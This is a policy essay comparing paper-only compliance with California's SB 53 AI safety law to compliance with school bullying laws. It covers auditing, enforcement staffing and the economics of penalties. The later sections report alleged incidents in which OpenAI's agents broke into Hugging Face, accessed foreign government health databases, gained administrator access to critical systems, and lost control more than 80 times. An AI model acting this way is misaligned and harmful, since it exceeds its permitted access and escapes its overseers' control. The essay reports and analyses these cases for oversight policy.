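Business groups have used the shortage as an argument against compulsory audits. In a letter opposing another Californian bill, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. They are partly right, but firms have little reason to train auditors for a service that no law requires and few companies buy. A fixed start date for compulsory audits, like the one dropped from SB 53, would give them more reason to do so.

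California's SB 813, as it stood in July 2026, would have created a commission to write standards for AI auditors and criteria for recognising the best of them. The Chamber objected that the commission's seven members could not know enough about every use of AI. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees company accountants. They also want different grades of certificate and separate qualifications for specialities, which could let some auditors start sooner.

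This would help because much of a compliance audit requires little knowledge of AI. An accounting firm could learn fairly quickly to check that a promised test has a dated record and that the right executive saw the result before release. Few people can judge whether the test would have detected a dangerous model, and a developer could pass many audits of its records before anyone qualified assessed the test itself.

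## How far does the school evidence carry over to AI developers?

The school evidence applies better to the agencies that enforce the AI laws than to the companies that must follow them. Frontier developers have the money that most schools lacked, so a lack of funds can't explain a skipped test. But developers have more freedom than schools to write their own rules, can break them more privately, and have rivals who may gain from any delay. This freedom, privacy and competition make paper-only compliance more likely, and SB 53's penalties are too small to offset them.

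### Money, staff and the number of organisations

AI developers have more money than schools, which makes them less likely to comply only on paper. The Allamuchy school district struggled to pay stipends of a few thousand dollars. A company that barely meets SB 53's revenue threshold could hire five safety testers for 0.5% of its revenue, assuming each costs $500,000 a year. Knowledge of how to test for a risk is harder to buy. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, much as many schools had to prevent bullying without knowing which programmes worked.

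The enforcers look more like the schools. California funded ten posts for SB 53 at its two main agencies, which must compete for experts with the companies they oversee. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) advised the state on putting the law into practice. One of them now works at the Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. If the agencies lack the staff to check compliance, a developer has less reason to do more than the paperwork.

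Legislatures have often left schools, like AI developers, to check themselves. *Accountability and Funding for State-Level School Physical Education and Recess Laws* reviewed the state laws in force in December 2024 and found that 96% of states required physical education in elementary schools and 43% required recess. Most of the laws had no specific language on accountability, and virtually none mentioned funding. California and New York, which now rely heavily on AI developers' own reports, were among the states whose laws had school districts report their own compliance.

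The small number of developers makes paper compliance less likely. New Jersey had roughly 600 school districts to watch, while only five of the nine companies in the July 2026 safety index had published a framework. A few people could read all five closely every year. But one lawsuit could occupy most of California's enforcement team, and five companies are too few for the statistical comparisons that researchers made between schools.

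### Who writes the rule

Developers have more control over their rules than schools do, which makes paper compliance more likely. School districts also wrote their own policies, many of them vague, but state law often fixed some of the content, and the staff who had to follow a policy could rarely change it. Some participants in *Power and resistance in schools* saw policy as a job for senior leaders, and one found the idea of influencing it intimidating. A developer's leaders can amend their framework themselves and then have up to 30 days to publish their reasons.

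Developers also helped shape the law that requires the frameworks. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. The California Legislature's analysis records that late amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually caused harm. That change turned out to matter within a year. School boards and teachers' groups lobby too, but no single district has comparable influence over a state's bullying law.

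### What outsiders can see and count

Pupils can see whether a teacher stops a fight, and Iowa's researchers could ask them. At an AI developer, perhaps a few dozen people know whether a promised test took place, and the company pays most of them. This makes it more likely that a developer will comply only on paper.

An auditor with enough access could check an AI developer more thoroughly than an inspector could check a school, because a test on a company's computers usually leaves a log, while a teacher's quiet word with a bully leaves no record. Trade secrets need not prevent this. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they pay to attack their systems.

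The rarity of catastrophes is a bigger problem. About 20% of pupils report bullying, so a survey of roughly 6,000 pupils in each of two groups would usually detect a fall to 18% (real surveys need more, since pupils at the same school have similar experiences). If a safety framework halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1% (both figures are invented), the chance of ten years without one would rise from 82% to 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be likely with or without the framework. A developer with an empty framework could point to the same record as a careful developer, which also makes paper compliance more likely.

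### Rivals, employees, courts and customers

Commercial rivalry makes paper compliance more likely. A developer that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor, whereas a school that spends a week investigating a complaint does not lose pupils to a school that ignores one. OpenAI and Anthropic both list competitors' conduct in their frameworks as a reason to do less. Rivalry can also lead a company to support stricter rules for everyone, as OpenAI did when it asked California to strengthen SB 53.

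Whistleblower protections point in the other direction. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lets a judge award legal fees to a covered employee who wins a retaliation case. A judge can also block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether such retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. Large developers must show internal complaints to their directors every quarter, but need not show a director any complaint that accuses that director. These protections are stronger than a worried teacher might expect, but they cover few people, whereas bullied pupils and their parents can complain without risking a career.

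Courts also make paper compliance less likely, because a developer could face claims under several laws for the same conduct. But courts can strike laws down. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is arguing that a California law requiring summaries of training data violates its freedom of speech. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts worry that a ruling on appeal could nullify other transparency laws, including ones already in force.

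Customers and investors can act faster than courts. Parents who distrust a school may have to move house, while a business can often switch to another company's model within weeks. The threat of losing customers makes paper compliance less likely, but mainly for promises that customers care about. A bank will probably leave a developer that exposes its data, but it has less reason to leave one that skipped a biological weapons test, since any harm would fall mostly on other people.

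### Would SB 53 pay for a $10 million safeguard?

Much of this pressure has to come from outside SB 53. A safeguard makes financial sense for a company if C < p × (F + L), where C is the cost of the safeguard, p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and L is the company's other losses after detection. SB 53 caps F at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.005% for one with $20 billion.

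Suppose the safeguard costs $10 million, an invented figure. The penalty alone could never justify it, because even a company certain to be caught would save $9 million by skipping the safeguard and paying the $1 million penalty. For the safeguard to be worth its cost, the other losses from being caught would have to exceed C/p − F, where C is the cost of the safeguard, p is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty. The table calculates this threshold for several invented detection chances, using the two revenues as examples.

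| Chance of detection | Other losses must exceed | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 million | 1.8% | 0.05% |
| 50% | $19 million | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | $99 million | 20% | 0.5% |
| 5% | $199 million | 40% | 1% |
| 1% | $999 million | 200% | 5% |

At a 10% chance of detection, the statutory penalty would account for only 1% of the deterrent, so SB 53 relies on reputation to make a company adopt expensive safeguards. The larger company would need to fear losing 0.5% of its sales, which a scandal could plausibly cause, while the smaller company would need to fear losing 20% of its revenue. Reputation therefore probably works best on the largest companies.

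A court could raise the penalty by counting many violations. Nolan wrote that the alleged breach over GPT-5.3-Codex could cost OpenAI millions of dollars, which assumes more than one violation. If the chance of detection were 10% and the developer faced no other losses, the state would need to prove more than 100 violations for the expected penalty to exceed the cost of the $10 million safeguard.

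Larger penalties would change the result. The European Union's maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million, which would justify the safeguard if the chance of detection exceeded about 1.7%. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $500 million to train (another invented figure) could have brought a $50 million penalty, which would have justified the safeguard only if the chance of detection exceeded 20%. A skipped test alone would not have triggered that penalty.

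A safeguard can also pay for itself. If an accident would cost the company $1 billion, a safeguard that lowered the yearly chance of it by slightly more than one percentage point would be worth $10 million even without a regulator. For the same reason, some factories followed their plans for reducing toxic chemicals. This gives developers a reason to prevent accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, where they bear much of the cost. The incentive is weaker for the worst catastrophes, because a company can lose no more than it is worth, however many other people are harmed.

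For many safeguards, the main cost is delay. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a year (again an invented figure), waiting four weeks to finish a test would cost about $77 million in sales. At a 10% chance of detection, the other losses from being caught would have to exceed about $768 million to outweigh those lost sales.

### Do the predictions fit what developers have done?

The inequality predicts that developers will do what is cheap and visible and neglect what is expensive and hidden. In a study of the 2023 White House commitments, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but the average score for protecting model weights was only 17%. This seems to fit the prediction, although hidden work would have scored badly in that study even if the companies had done it.

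However, Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in. These delays probably cost far more than any penalty under SB 53. The companies must have feared other losses, expected some benefit, or cared about the danger itself, so the size of the statutory penalty is a poor guide to what they will do. There are no comparable cases for most other developers.

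If a lack of money were the main obstacle, richer companies should keep more of their promises. Members of the Frontier Model Forum did score higher than other companies on the White House commitments, but Apple, one of the world's richest companies, came last, partly because it signed so late. OpenAI came first, but California now accuses it of ignoring its own policies. Money may help a company keep its promises, but it is evidently not enough.

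The same explanation predicts that enforcers with few staff will wait for a scandal. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If that is right, an inspector who visited beforehand might have foreseen it, but SB 53 did not assign anyone to inspect. The state has announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex in the ten months since the complaint, although it may be investigating in private. Both cases fit the prediction, but they involve only one developer and one state, so they support it only weakly.

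Edelman's research predicts that when rules are vague, companies will argue over what their documents mean, and courts will gradually accept those documents as proof of compliance. OpenAI has already done the first, defending its release of GPT-5.3-Codex with a narrower reading of its own framework. But no court has ruled on a framework under SB 53, and California sued OpenAI under older laws without treating its framework as a defence. SB 53's duties also add to those under other laws, so a framework should give developers less legal protection than harassment procedures gave employers.

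Vague rules are also likely to become vaguer once breaking a specific one carries a penalty. The Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks show little sign of a general decline so far, since some rose and others fell between December 2025 and July 2026. However, these grades measure more than precision, and seven months is too short to show a trend.

The means–ends gap may matter more than the policy–practice gap for AI developers, because they have the money to carry out their policies but nobody is sure which policies work. The clearest example is SB 53 itself. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI could therefore have followed the reporting rule without reporting an attack that, according to the California Attorney General's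 Office, lasted two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained access to foreign government databases containing health information and, in another attack, obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. A reporting rule ought to cover such incidents, but SB 53 probably would not have required reports of these either.

Yet the same complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies, which would be a policy–practice gap. Some research on bullying leaves it similarly unclear whether a policy was inadequate or staff did not follow it. *How Adherence to an Evidence-Based Targeted Intervention Procedure* cites studies in which teachers had good guidelines for stopping a particular case of bullying, but the bullying continued 20–30% of the time. Those studies did not check whether teachers had followed the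 guidelines. OpenAI's monitoring might likewise have failed for either reason. Until a court or an outside reviewer establishes which, the case cannot show which gap matters more.

### Reasons to expect better from developers

One objection to the comparison with schools is that AI developers are watched more closely. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes growing scrutiny from regulators, including reports of a Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other developers. California's Attorney General and a state senator have also introduced a bill to impose "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Watchdog groups, journalists and competitors check the companies' safety documents for mistakes, and few school districts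 can have had so many people checking their bullying policies.

Developers also made many of their promises before any law required them. SB 53's findings describe published frameworks as an existing industry practice. Schools usually adopted bullying policies because a legislature told them to, so many staff may never have believed in them. Short and Toffel found that industrial plants were more likely to keep promises they had made without an explicit threat. SB 53 could therefore work mainly by making willing companies keep their promises. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls compulsory transparency the right starting point.

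Finally, a developer's statements about safety can lead to a lawsuit. The state will rarely sue a head teacher who exaggerates a school's response to bullying, but a large developer that knowingly lies about following its framework violates SB 53. Customers and investors misled by the lie may also sue.

These are good reasons to expect the best-known developers to do more than the average school. But public attention tends to follow a scandal, and it falls mainly on the companies that disclose the most. Voluntary promises also proved easy to withdraw when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. And the evidence needed to prove in a lawsuit that a statement was false is usually inside the company.

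### Reasons to expect worse

ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Schools had weak inspections too, but thousands of pupils, parents and teachers saw what happened each day. Most people who could be harmed by an AI developer's mistake have no way to notice it in advance. Brundage and colleagues also consider outside scrutiny of AI less rigorous than scrutiny of food supplies, consumer products or company accounts.

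AI also changes faster than schools do. Bullying laws seemed to take two years or more to have their full effect, and a developer may replace its leading model several times in that period. By the time a regulator has learned from one model's failures, a newer model may pose different risks.

The most serious difference between schools and AI developers is how visible the harm from neglect is. When schools neglect their bullying policies, children are hurt, but the state can learn from complaints and survey answers. A developer could neglect its framework for years without visible harm, and the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe. Giving inspectors access can remedy secrecy, and continuous reviews could partly keep up with new models, but neither would let regulators count the disasters a framework had prevented.

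Near misses are the best available substitute. OpenAI reported 80 or more losses of control to California, which is enough to measure progress. If the company counted incidents the same way and did a similar amount of testing, a fall from 80 to 40 would be hard to attribute to chance. But that figure covers only one company, and SB 53 does not require the others to report most incidents of this kind.
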